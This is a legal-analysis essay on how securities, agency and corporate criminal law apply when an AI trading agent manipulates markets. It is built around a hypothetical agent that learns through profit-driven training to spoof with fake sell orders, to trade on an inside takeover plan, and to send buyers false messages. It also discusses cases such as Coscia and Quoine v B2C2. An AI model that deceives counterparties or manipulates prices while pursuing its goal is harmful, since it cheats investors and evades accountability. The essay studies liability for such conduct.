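Suppose the trading agent is about to buy 2,000 shares when the best buy order is at $20.00 and the best sell order is at $20.04. It places three sell orders for 10,000 shares each, at $20.03, $20.02 and $20.01. Only a few thousand shares usually change hands at a time, so the sudden supply makes other traders' software withdraw its buy orders and cut its selling prices. Six-tenths of a second later, a genuine seller is offering shares at $19.97. The agent cancels its three unfilled sell orders and buys 2,000 shares from that seller, saving 7 cents a share, or $140. Doing this 200 times a day would save the firm $28,000 a day.

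Suppose also that the share trades on both American and European exchanges, and the agent does the same on each. The table compares three versions of the facts. In the middle one, a manager saw this pattern in a test log and let the agent trade anyway.

| Rule | Nobody at the firm knew | A manager had read the log | A trader ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2) (purpose) | No violation | Uncertain; a court would have to infer purpose | Violation |
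| Rule 10b-5 (scienter) | No violation | Probably a violation, through recklessness | Violation |
| Market Abuse Regulation (effect) | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Section 9(a)(2) covers these orders even though they never traded, because courts count bids and offers as "transactions". The orders also lowered the price. But the firm's purpose, and presumably the manager's, was to make money. According to Cote, the section requires "manipulative motive and willfulness", which courts normally infer from the circumstances. The manager let the agent continue, which might support that inference, particularly if the log showed that the agent's profits depended on the cancelled orders.

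Rule 10b-5 is easier to apply to the manager, because reading the log and still letting the agent trade looks like an extreme departure from ordinary care. If nobody had read the log, the SEC would have to argue that failing to test the agent was itself an extreme departure. The European regulator would have to show that 30,000 shares appeared to be for sale when, judging by the agent's past behaviour, they were not. It would not need to argue that anyone had departed so far from ordinary care.

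The outcomes would be similar if the agent had traded futures in Chicago. The spoofing ban would apply only if someone intended to cancel the orders, and Rule 180.1 would cover the reckless manager. In every version, a prison sentence would require proof of more than the European fine does.

### Whose information counts in insider dealing

Insider dealing means trading on important information that the public does not have. Suppose the trading firm also advises companies on takeovers. Someone saves a bid plan to a shared drive, and the agent reads it and buys shares in the target company. No human who works with the agent knows about the bid.

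Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person generally trades "on the basis of" inside information if they were aware of it when they traded. The EU regulation requires the person to have possessed and used the information, though the EU's top court held in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) that a regulator may presume use when someone with inside information trades. It therefore matters whether the law treats what an AI agent has read as known to the firm.

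Firms that keep their advisers and traders apart have a defence, but its drafters had human traders in mind. The American rule protects a company if the "individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies to keep it that way. The EU version similarly refers to the natural person who made the decision. When an agent decides to buy, there is no such individual. A court might conclude that the defence is unavailable, in which case a firm that stored files carelessly could face heavy liability. Or it might treat the manager who deployed the agent as the decision-maker, and the firm could then escape liability because that manager was unaware of the information.

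The puzzle does not arise for the British criminal offense in the Criminal Justice Act 1993. That offense applies only to individuals who know that they have inside information, so neither the firm nor the agent could commit it.

### Proving what a program was for

Prosecutors have already proved intent in cases where software placed every order. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs named Flash Trader and Quote Trader. In one round of copper trading, his software offered to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), which was above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand raised the price, and the five contracts sold. To buy them back, the software bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, the small order traded, and the software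 cancelled the large ones. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million in around ten weeks. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

On appeal, Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) pointed to the design of Coscia's programs. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, had testified that Coscia wanted something "like a decoy" that would "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when one was partly filled, or when the small order was completely filled. The trading record matched this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large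 ones. According to one study, 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

Ripple distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful orders with built-in conditions, such as "fill-or-kill" orders, which the exchange cancels if it cannot fill them completely at once. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will trade, whereas the judge wrote that Coscia had "the present intent to always cancel". This distinction is hard to apply to an agent that recalculates its next move whenever the market changes. The agent may have no plan to cancel when it places an order, but may have learned to respond to the market in ways that nearly always lead to cancellation.

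Nasdaq runs an auction each afternoon to set closing prices. The SEC (2014) found that Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, manipulated those prices with an algorithm code-named Gravy. If buyers wanted more shares in the auction than sellers were offering, Athena would commit to sell there. In the last two seconds before the close, Gravy bought enough shares to push up the closing price, and Athena sold at the higher price. Its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks during those seconds. The spoofing ban did not apply to shares, and it would not have covered Athena's orders anyway, because they were meant to trade and did. But Athena's own emails, in which staff wrote about "owning the game", helped the SEC show that the firm knew its algorithm was moving prices. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested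 the evidence.

Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader later accused of contributing to the 2010 "flash crash". According to the CFTC (2018), the software's "Back-of-Book" function kept changing the size of Sarao's large orders by one contract, which sent them to the back of the queue at that price, where they were less likely to trade. If anyone filled part of an order, the function immediately cancelled the rest.

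The Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Thakkar argued that he had never met Sarao in person, that Sarao had only mentioned wanting to stay at the back of the queue, and that Edge earned about $24,000 for the software and no share of Sarao's millions. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury deadlocked on the spoofing counts, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

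Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*, describes a settlement in which the CFTC dropped its civil claims against Thakkar while his company, Edge, accepted an order to pay $72,600. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty* (2020) presents the order as establishing that software firms can be liable for aiding spoofers. The precedent is modest because Edge consented to the findings, so the CFTC did not have to prove them at trial. Edge had also built a custom feature for one customer. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model and does not know the trader who connects it to an exchange would be much harder to convict than Thakkar.

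### When nobody wrote the strategy

Park could explain what Coscia's programs were for because Coscia had told him and Park had written the cancellation rules himself. When an agent learns its strategy, no one writes a rule to cancel a large order when the small one trades. Its engineers choose a reward, such as profit after costs, and let the agent try many actions in a simulated or historical market. Training adjusts the agent's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that actions that earned more become more likely. If a prosecutor asked the engineers what the program was for, they could truthfully say it was for making money.

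Investigators could still compile trading statistics for an AI agent. Four of the six pieces of evidence that Ripple relied on were figures of this kind about Coscia's orders. But these figures helped to convict Coscia because he had commissioned a program that traded in that way. Similar figures for a learned strategy would show that the agent behaves like a spoofer, but not that any human chose or wanted the behaviour.

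Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, expects both intent and the "manipulative act" to be hard to prove for some AI systems. Algorithms that Rauterberg and colleagues trained only to maximise profit have already learned to manipulate a simulated market.

Investigators would have to look instead at the firm's conduct, including whether its engineers penalised cancelled orders during training, which tests it ran, and what it did after the first alert. Such evidence can be revealing. According to the allegations against Lek Securities, the broker installed a control in February 2013 that blocked a customer whose orders on one side of the market outnumbered those on the other side by ten. Within a week it had raised Avalon's limit to 100. A trading firm that loosened a similar limit because the limit was reducing its agent's profits would have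 trouble persuading a jury that it did not expect the spoofing.

### Alternatives to proving intent

Scholars have offered several remedies, and they disagree mainly about how to catch manipulation without also catching honest trading that looks like it.

Gregory Scopino, whose 2015 article Rauterberg cites, would make more use of CFTC-registered firms' existing duty to supervise their business diligently. A regulator would then need to prove poor supervision rather than a plan to manipulate. This is attractive because it requires no new law, but the experience with Lek Securities is discouraging. In November 2013 a New York Stock Exchange panel found that the broker had failed to supervise and control strategies including layering. According to the SEC, Avalon's layering continued through the broker for almost three more years.

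Yesha Yadav is more pessimistic. She argued in 2016 that intent is too hard to prove in algorithmic markets and that the usual alternatives also fit badly. Negligence is a poor test because a careful firm's algorithm can still go wrong unpredictably, and strict liability could leave firms paying for losses they could not have prevented. The objection to strict liability is stronger for a market-wide crash than for the trading agent's $140 rounds, since a firm could at least give back what the spoofing earned.

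Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer who wrote about "black box" AI in 2018, proposed a sliding scale for the intent test. Courts would apply the ordinary test where humans supervise a system closely and can see how it reaches decisions, and relax it as the system becomes more autonomous and opaque. Bathaee opposed blanket strict liability, partly because small firms might not be able to bear the risk. A sliding scale would discourage firms from making their agents opaque to avoid blame, but judges would need a way to measure opacity, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about it.

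Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor, went further in 2021 and proposed dropping scienter and focusing on the harm trading causes. She reasoned that an algorithm cannot legally have scienter, and that investigators can rarely determine the intent of the human behind it except in egregious cases. She also doubted that making algorithms more transparent would solve the problem.

A test based on harm is difficult because honest trading can also move prices. A pension fund that sells two million shares to pay its members may push the price down much further than the agent's 30,000 did, and people who sell just afterwards will get less for their shares. The law needs a way to distinguish such trading from manipulation. The EU regulation's test of whether trading gives a false signal is probably the best candidate, because the pension fund really is selling.

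Even so, Azzutti's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), finds the European regime inadequate. It separates cases in which an AI system is the victim of manipulation, causes it by accident, serves a human manipulator, or manipulates on its own. Azzutti considers the EU's prohibitions uncertain and its enforcement fragmented, and recommends a definition centred on harm and several layers of liability. Europe's experience therefore suggests that removing the intent requirement solves only part of the problem, since regulators must still detect the conduct and agree on what counts as manipulation.

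Rauterberg would rely less on punishing individuals and more on rules that apply in advance to everyone in the market, with lower penalties and less attention to intent. Exchanges and brokers, which every order passes through, would have a large role. Tom Lin, another law professor, would rely more on enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he wants harsher penalties for financial firms whose AI is involved in misconduct, and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. Critics of such case-by-case regulation say it leaves firms unsure of the rules, and Lin answers that regulators should publish clear guidance. A more basic problem is that a court can increase a penalty only after it finds a violation, and it can't find one if the rule requires scienter and nobody at the firm had it.

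In June 2026, Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, said that agentic AI directly threatens a doctrine "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" (Davis Polk, *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). Davis Polk reports that he also observes in a companion article that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why".

This may soon be a problem for ordinary investors too. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports that Robinhood, an American brokerage, has launched a platform that lets AI agents trade in customers' accounts. If one of those agents spoofs, a customer who only asked it to make money has no scienter, and Scopino's duty to supervise would not apply to someone who isn't registered with the CFTC. A rule based on effect alone could make that customer liable for orders that lasted six-tenths of a second. It would make more sense to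 hold the brokerage responsible, since it can monitor every order its customers' agents send and block the ones that look like spoofing.

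## When an agent's act or knowledge counts as its principal's

A company cannot itself act or form an intention, so when a court finds that a trading firm lied to a fund or meant to move a price, it relies on a rule of attribution, which treats one party's act or state of mind as another's. Agency law supplies such rules for contracts and civil wrongs, and corporate criminal law has its own. Judges developed both for companies that act through people. Courts can apply these rules fairly easily to an AI agent's acts, but they have difficulty when they must also find that someone had knowledge or intent.

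### How a human agent binds a principal

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The leading American summary of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

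A principal can authorize a step without spelling it out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although two other carriers charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the choice was reasonable given the urgency, so the assistant had implied authority and can claim the money back.

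Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for a principal, if the principal did something to create that belief. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses two American cases with opposite results. In one, Albert Arillotta emailed the railway company CSX, bought scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for about $116,000 that bounced. His email address used the domain name of Recovery Express, a company whose office he shared, so CSX sued Recovery Express. CSX lost because an email address does not show that its holder may buy railcars. The judge remarked that otherwise even the night watchman could bind a company.

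In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company wanted singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with their recordings. It had told its hiring agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised payment without conditions, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to that promise because the singers had no reason to suspect a limit on the agent's authority.

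Employers are also liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or deceit) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is within that scope, even if the employer has banned speeding. The employer is usually not liable if the driver takes the van on a private weekend trip, which judges have called a "frolic" since 1834.

Courts also generally treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's job, even if the agent never passed it on. For example, if an agent buys goods for a dealer knowing that they are stolen, the dealer cannot later claim to have bought them innocently.

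### Why a program is an instrument and not an agent

Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent or a principal, and "person" includes companies and governments but not software. DeMott explains that agency law therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American legislation on electronic contracts uses the term "electronic agent", but the official commentary to the main model statute describes such an agent as a machine and a tool.

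This has one disadvantage for firms that use AI agents. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, even if it malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected. If the trading agent sells shares to the fund at a foolish price, the firm cannot escape the contract by arguing that the agent had gone off on business of its own. Whether the firm must also pay for harm the agent causes depends on other rules, such as negligence.

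The firm benefits, however, when the dispute is about what it knew. Suppose again that someone saves a secret takeover plan to a shared drive. If a human trader at the firm reads the plan, a court can attribute the trader's knowledge to the firm. If only the AI agent reads it, there is no knowledge to attribute, because the AI is legally an instrument rather than an agent, and a company doesn't know the contents of a fax just because its machine printed it.

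Judges could change this by treating AI agents as legal agents, but Desai and Riedl advise against it. An agency relationship requires the consent of both sides, which software cannot give. Agency law also controls human agents through penalties. An agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay or owe damages, and one who hides that they are acting for someone else can become personally bound by the contract. These penalties don't work on a program, which has no money to lose and cannot be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

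Desai and Riedl would rely more on engineering, especially on the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another's. For example, a shop's interface can reject an AI agent's order if it exceeds the customer's spending limit. This should prevent many unauthorised purchases, but it would do less to prevent spoofing, because each fake order looks valid when the exchange receives it.

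### Quoine v. B2C2: the programmer's state of mind

The best-known decision on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. A program set Quoine's prices using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the number of open orders on the exchange fell.

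B2C2, another market-maker, traded through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen wanted it to keep running even if there were no orders, so he had set a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the list was so thin that Quoine's platform calculated two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now Boonen's deep price. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, citing a term that made completed orders irreversible.

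Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered and at what time.

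At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared the software to a kitchen blender. One learns what a blender was meant to do by asking the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But the person who switches on trading software may know little about how it works, so the judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code.

The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld this approach by four votes to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The majority extended the relevant period to the moment of the contract, because a programmer, or someone running the program, might learn of a mistake after the code was written and leave the program on to profit from it. It asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the deep price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such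 a mistake.

The majority answered no. Boonen had lowered the deep price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and his main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that this proved he knew there had been a mistake, but the majority said the email showed only what he thought afterwards. B2C2 won its contract claim. The analysis of Boonen's mind was not the only reason, because the majority had also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about any term of the contract.

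Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it wrong to ignore the circumstances of the trades just because computers had made them. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening, and Boonen's email made the answer obvious. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

### Why the test strains when behaviour is learned

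Both courts stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The trial judge left open what should happen when a computer could be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* draws the same distinction and classes many machine-learning systems as non-deterministic, because their output can vary even when the input does not.

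The Quoine test, however, depends on being able to trace an output back to somebody's decision, and randomness does not necessarily prevent that. A program that tosses a virtual coin to choose between two prices is not deterministic, but its programmer knows both prices and can explain them. A trained trading agent might respond identically to identical market data every time, even though no human chose any of its responses. Boonen could explain the figure of 10 bitcoin because he had typed it, but the trading firm's engineers could not explain one of their agent's prices in this way.

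It may also be unclear which engineer's knowledge counts. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) noted that Boonen was easy to identify as the programmer, and that a court would find this much harder with a team. It added that the arguments might have been harder to resolve if Boonen had not fixed the software's price limits in advance. An AI agent's engineers may work for different companies, and if the agent keeps learning while it trades, there is no clear date when the programming ended.

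Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that this is a general problem for rules that trace an outcome back to a human source whenever a system's behaviour is partly random, changes as it interacts with users and adapts to new settings. For torts, they would make businesses pay under strict or no-fault schemes instead of trying to trace the cause. That could compensate the people who sold shares too cheaply to the trading firm, but it would not settle whether anyone had committed fraud.

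The part of the Quoine test that the Court of Appeal added is more useful for learned behaviour. It covers anyone running the program who finds out what it is doing and leaves it on, such as the manager who read the trading agent's log. Mance's test could also cover learned behaviour, since it does not depend on how the software was made. But he proposed it for undoing a bargain, which takes away a windfall without blaming anyone. It would be hard to justify a criminal court imprisoning Boonen for what he would have thought if he had been awake and watching the trades.

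English courts had not faced the question by December 2020, according to SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020). It quotes a UK Supreme Court judge's 2018 remark that courts know how to identify "the governing mind of a corporation" and will be able to do the same for robots. That method may not carry over to robots, because courts find a corporation's governing mind by looking for a person.

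### American companies and the crimes of their employees

The U.S. Supreme Court applied respondeat superior, the rule that an employer answers for employees' wrongs, to a crime of intent in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to charge one dealer 18 cents to keep the dealer from shipping by water. A federal statute made such rebates a crime. The railroad objected that a conviction would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court still attributed the managers' knowledge and purposes to the railroad, reasoning that corporations did most business and that Congress could not control them if they were immune from prosecution.

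Federal courts now convict a company if an employee commits an offense within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and orders to obey the law are no defense. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. This was against company policy, and his managers had told him not to do it, but an appeals court still upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction.

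The trading firm could be guilty if it had told a human trader to obey securities law and the trader had spoofed anyway. But if an AI agent spoofs despite the same instruction, the instruction is good evidence that nobody at the firm had a guilty mind.

Courts disagree about whether a company can know something that no single employee knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by handing over several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction and upheld 31 convictions. In 2010 a different appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, rejected this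 reasoning under the False Claims Act, holding that a company does not know its claim is false just because different employees hold innocent pieces of information.

The more generous view would help a prosecutor if an engineer at the trading firm knew that the agent cancelled most of its large orders, a compliance officer knew what such a pattern usually means, and a manager knew that the agent was trading with real money. It would not help if one of those facts appeared only in the developer's test results, because the developer is a separate company. Even in the Bank of New England case, the jury had to find separately that the bank acted willfully, and combining what different employees knew does not establish purpose.

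Some judges have avoided the dispute by inferring that an unidentified employee must have known. In the 2008 appeals court ruling in *Tellabs v. Makor*, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An investor would not need to name the guilty official, because someone well informed must have approved so dramatic a statement. That inference is weak when an AI agent writes to investors, because the agent may send the message without anyone's approval.

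### English companies, from Tesco to the 2026 Act

English judges were much slower to convict companies of crimes that require intent. Under the identification doctrine, a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offense. In the leading case, *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When one shop ran out of the reduced packets, an assistant put out full-price ones. The shop's manager failed to notice, and a customer paid a shilling too much. Tesco had a defense if the fault was "another person's" and it had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person", so his carelessness was not attributed to Tesco.

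The doctrine protected large companies especially well, since their directors seldom deal with customers or place orders themselves. Parliament has now widened it twice. Since 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made a company guilty of an economic crime that one of its senior managers commits, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offense. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the extension, in section 250, came into force on 29 June 2026 and applies when the senior manager was acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Job title does not determine who counts as a senior manager. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the term is likely to cover anyone who plays a significant role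 in decisions about a substantial part of the organization's activities. The head of algorithmic trading at the trading firm would probably qualify, but an engineer who tests the agent would not.

Section 199 of the 2023 Act created a separate offense of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. According to Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, a prosecutor must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud, intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it shows that it probably had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Associated persons include employees, agents and others who perform services for the organisation. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A trading firm with 60 staff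 could therefore qualify through its turnover and assets. The offense covers fraud but not market manipulation.

Suppose the firm's AI agent sends buyers false messages about how many shares the firm still holds. A junior engineer discovers this, sees that it helps the firm, and dishonestly keeps the messages going. If that makes her guilty of fraud, an American court could attribute her fraud to the firm and convict it. An English court could not convict the firm under section 250, because she is not a senior manager, but it could under section 199 if the firm is large and its procedures were poor. If the head of trading had done the same, section 250 would apply too, and good procedures would be no defence to that charge.

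### Nothing to pass on

| Rule | The human wrong or knowledge it requires | How that reaches the company |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed knowledge | An agent knows a fact | The fact matters to the agent's job |
| US respondeat superior | An employee commits the offense | The employee acted within the scope of the job and partly to benefit the company |
| Identification doctrine | Someone who is the company's directing mind commits the offense | That person's acts and intent are the company's own |
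| Section 250 (UK) | A senior manager commits the offense | The manager acted within actual or apparent authority |
| Section 199 (UK) | An associated person commits fraud | The person intended to benefit the organisation, which cannot show reasonable procedures |

Every rule in the table requires that a human being, or occasionally another company, did or knew something. In the version of the trading agent's spoofing where nobody at the firm knew, a prosecutor who wants to convict the firm must first find someone who committed the offense, which requires an intent to cancel the orders. The AI agent placed and cancelled them, but it is not an employee, a senior manager or an associated person, and it cannot commit an offense. The engineers and the manager did not intend the cancellations, so the prosecutor never gets to consider the scope of anyone's job or the quality of the firm's procedures.

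Even under section 199, which punishes an organisation for poor prevention, the prosecutor must prove a fraud before the organisation's procedures matter. A large firm with no procedures at all would therefore not be guilty if its AI agent lied and no person was dishonest. A developer that runs the agent for the firm might count as an associated person, but the developer would have to commit the fraud.

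The obstacle also exists in civil law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable under respondeat superior only if the employee committed a tort, and software that owes no legal duties cannot commit one. The paper gives this as one reason to impose duties on AI agents directly. Civil courts can avoid the problem more easily, though, by asking whether the firm itself was careless, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot.

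### Diamantis and the extended corporate mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that courts must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide.

Diamantis borrows from a theory in the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Philosophers dispute the theory, but Diamantis needs only a legal version of it, in which a company's mind includes the systems it uses to remember and decide.

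A court would need to know which systems' acts count as a company's own. Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, looks to the reasons for making companies answer for employees, which are that companies control employees and benefit from their work. Both reasons apply to the trading agent, because the firm can restrict it or switch it off and makes money from it. They apply less clearly when several companies are involved. If a brokerage's customer runs an agent on a developer's model, the customer keeps the trading profits, the brokerage and the developer collect fees, and any of the three could stop the agent. Unless courts decide how much control and benefit is enough, all three might be liable, or each might plausibly blame the others.

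After attributing the conduct, the court must find a state of mind. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis proposes that when a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, a court should attribute to the company the mental state it would have if employees had behaved the same way. He does not claim that the algorithm has a mind.

In the trading agent's case, a jury would ask what it would conclude if human traders had placed and cancelled the same orders. It would probably infer that they intended to cancel, much as jurors could infer Michael Coscia's intent partly from how rarely his large orders traded. The court would then attribute that intent to the firm, even though no employee had it.

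The proposal also answers the insider dealing puzzle. If the agent reads a takeover plan and buys the target's shares, the firm would be treated as knowing about the bid. A sensible limit would be to count only information that the agent retrieved or used. Parity supports that limit, since a human trader does not know what is in an unopened file either. Treating a company as knowing everything on its servers would go too far, because a bank's servers hold millions of files and its advisers' secrets are supposed to stay hidden from its traders.

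### Slabe's objections and the replies

Slabe calls Diamantis's proposal elegant but prefers a new offense of failing to prevent harm by AI systems. He objects first that respondeat superior ignores the quality of a company's safeguards. A firm that tested its agent for months, limited its orders and stopped it at the first alert would be as guilty as one that did nothing.

This objection applies to respondeat superior in general. Hilton was convicted despite its instructions, and Diamantis wants the same rules for software as for staff. Safeguards can still help a firm in other ways. Under US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and sentencing guidelines can reduce the fine if the programme was effective. Good safeguards would also cut suspicious conduct short, and an agent stopped after three suspicious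 orders leaves much weaker evidence of intent than one that spoofs for a year.

Even so, Slabe's point has more force for AI agents than for employees. When a company is convicted for an employee's act, someone who worked there usually did something wrong. Under Diamantis's proposal, a company could be convicted of an intentional crime even though everyone involved had been careful. It would be misleading to say that such a company had "intent", and the company would have good reason to object to the conviction.

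Slabe also objects that an AI system has no state of mind, so a court would have to infer one from a pattern of injurious conduct, which may be difficult to prove. He cites METR, an evaluation organisation that has described how complex and expensive it is to investigate what AI agents did and why.

Courts routinely infer mental states from conduct, however. Diamantis, in *The Body Corporate*, notes that white-collar prosecutions generally depend on mens rea because the conduct is usually well documented, and that mental states can be shown only through circumstantial evidence. An exchange's records of the trading agent's orders would be more complete than most witnesses' memories. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes formal metrics for what a company knows, which could make findings about its mental state less dependent on a jury's impressions.

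Comparing agents with humans may cause more trouble than the records. LawAI warns that AI agents may soon act in ways no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and that jurors would struggle to say what a human who did those things would have intended. Spoofing is an easy case because people have done it, with and without software. Jurors would have much less basis for comparison if a thousand copies of an agent each placed one harmless-looking order and the orders together moved the price.

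Isolated acts are difficult for a different reason. If the agent sends the fund one false message about the firm's holdings, investigators have no pattern to examine. A human employee who sent it might have lied or misread a spreadsheet, and the message alone would not show which. Unlike with an employee, investigators can put the agent back in the same situation a thousand times, changing the figures in the spreadsheet to see whether it makes the false statement only when doing so helps to make the sale. They would need the same version of the agent and the information it had at the time, but a firm that expects to be judged on the results has little reason to keep either unless the law requires it.

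## Formal definitions of intent that can be tested on an algorithm

Rerunning an agent a thousand times helps only if investigators know which pattern of behaviour would amount to intent. English judges have avoided defining the word. In a 1985 murder case, Lord Bridge advised trial judges to leave its meaning to "the jury's good sense", as Ashton notes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Jurors may be able to judge a human defendant's intent because the defendant's motives resemble their own, but they have much less to go on with a trading agent. Several researchers have therefore written definitions precise enough to check against an algorithm.

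### Ashton's conditions for direct and oblique intent

Ashton, a computer scientist, built definitions of intent from English and American criminal law. An agent directly intends a result X = x by taking action a if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | The trading agent's sell orders |
|---|---|---|
| Free agency | The agent could have taken another action, a′ | It could have bought the shares without placing them |
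| Knowledge | The agent can observe or infer X = x | It sees the price fall |
| Foreseeable causality | By the agent's own estimate, a can cause x | It predicts that large sell orders lower the price |
| Aim | The agent aims at x, or some a′ was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause x | Simply buying was less likely to lower the price |

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. An agent can also intend a result even if it is mistaken about the facts. A bomber who has unknowingly bought a fake bomb from the police still intends the explosion.

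The second half of the aim condition is too broad, because almost any action makes some outcome more likely. An honest market-maker that posts a thousand offers knows it will cancel most of them, and it could not have cancelled any if it had posted none. On this test the market-maker directly intends to cancel, and the spoofing ban forbids posting offers with that intent. Ashton defends this half of the condition as a reflection of what courts do, since someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny meaning harm. But a court would do better to require a real aim, and it would then need a way to identify one.

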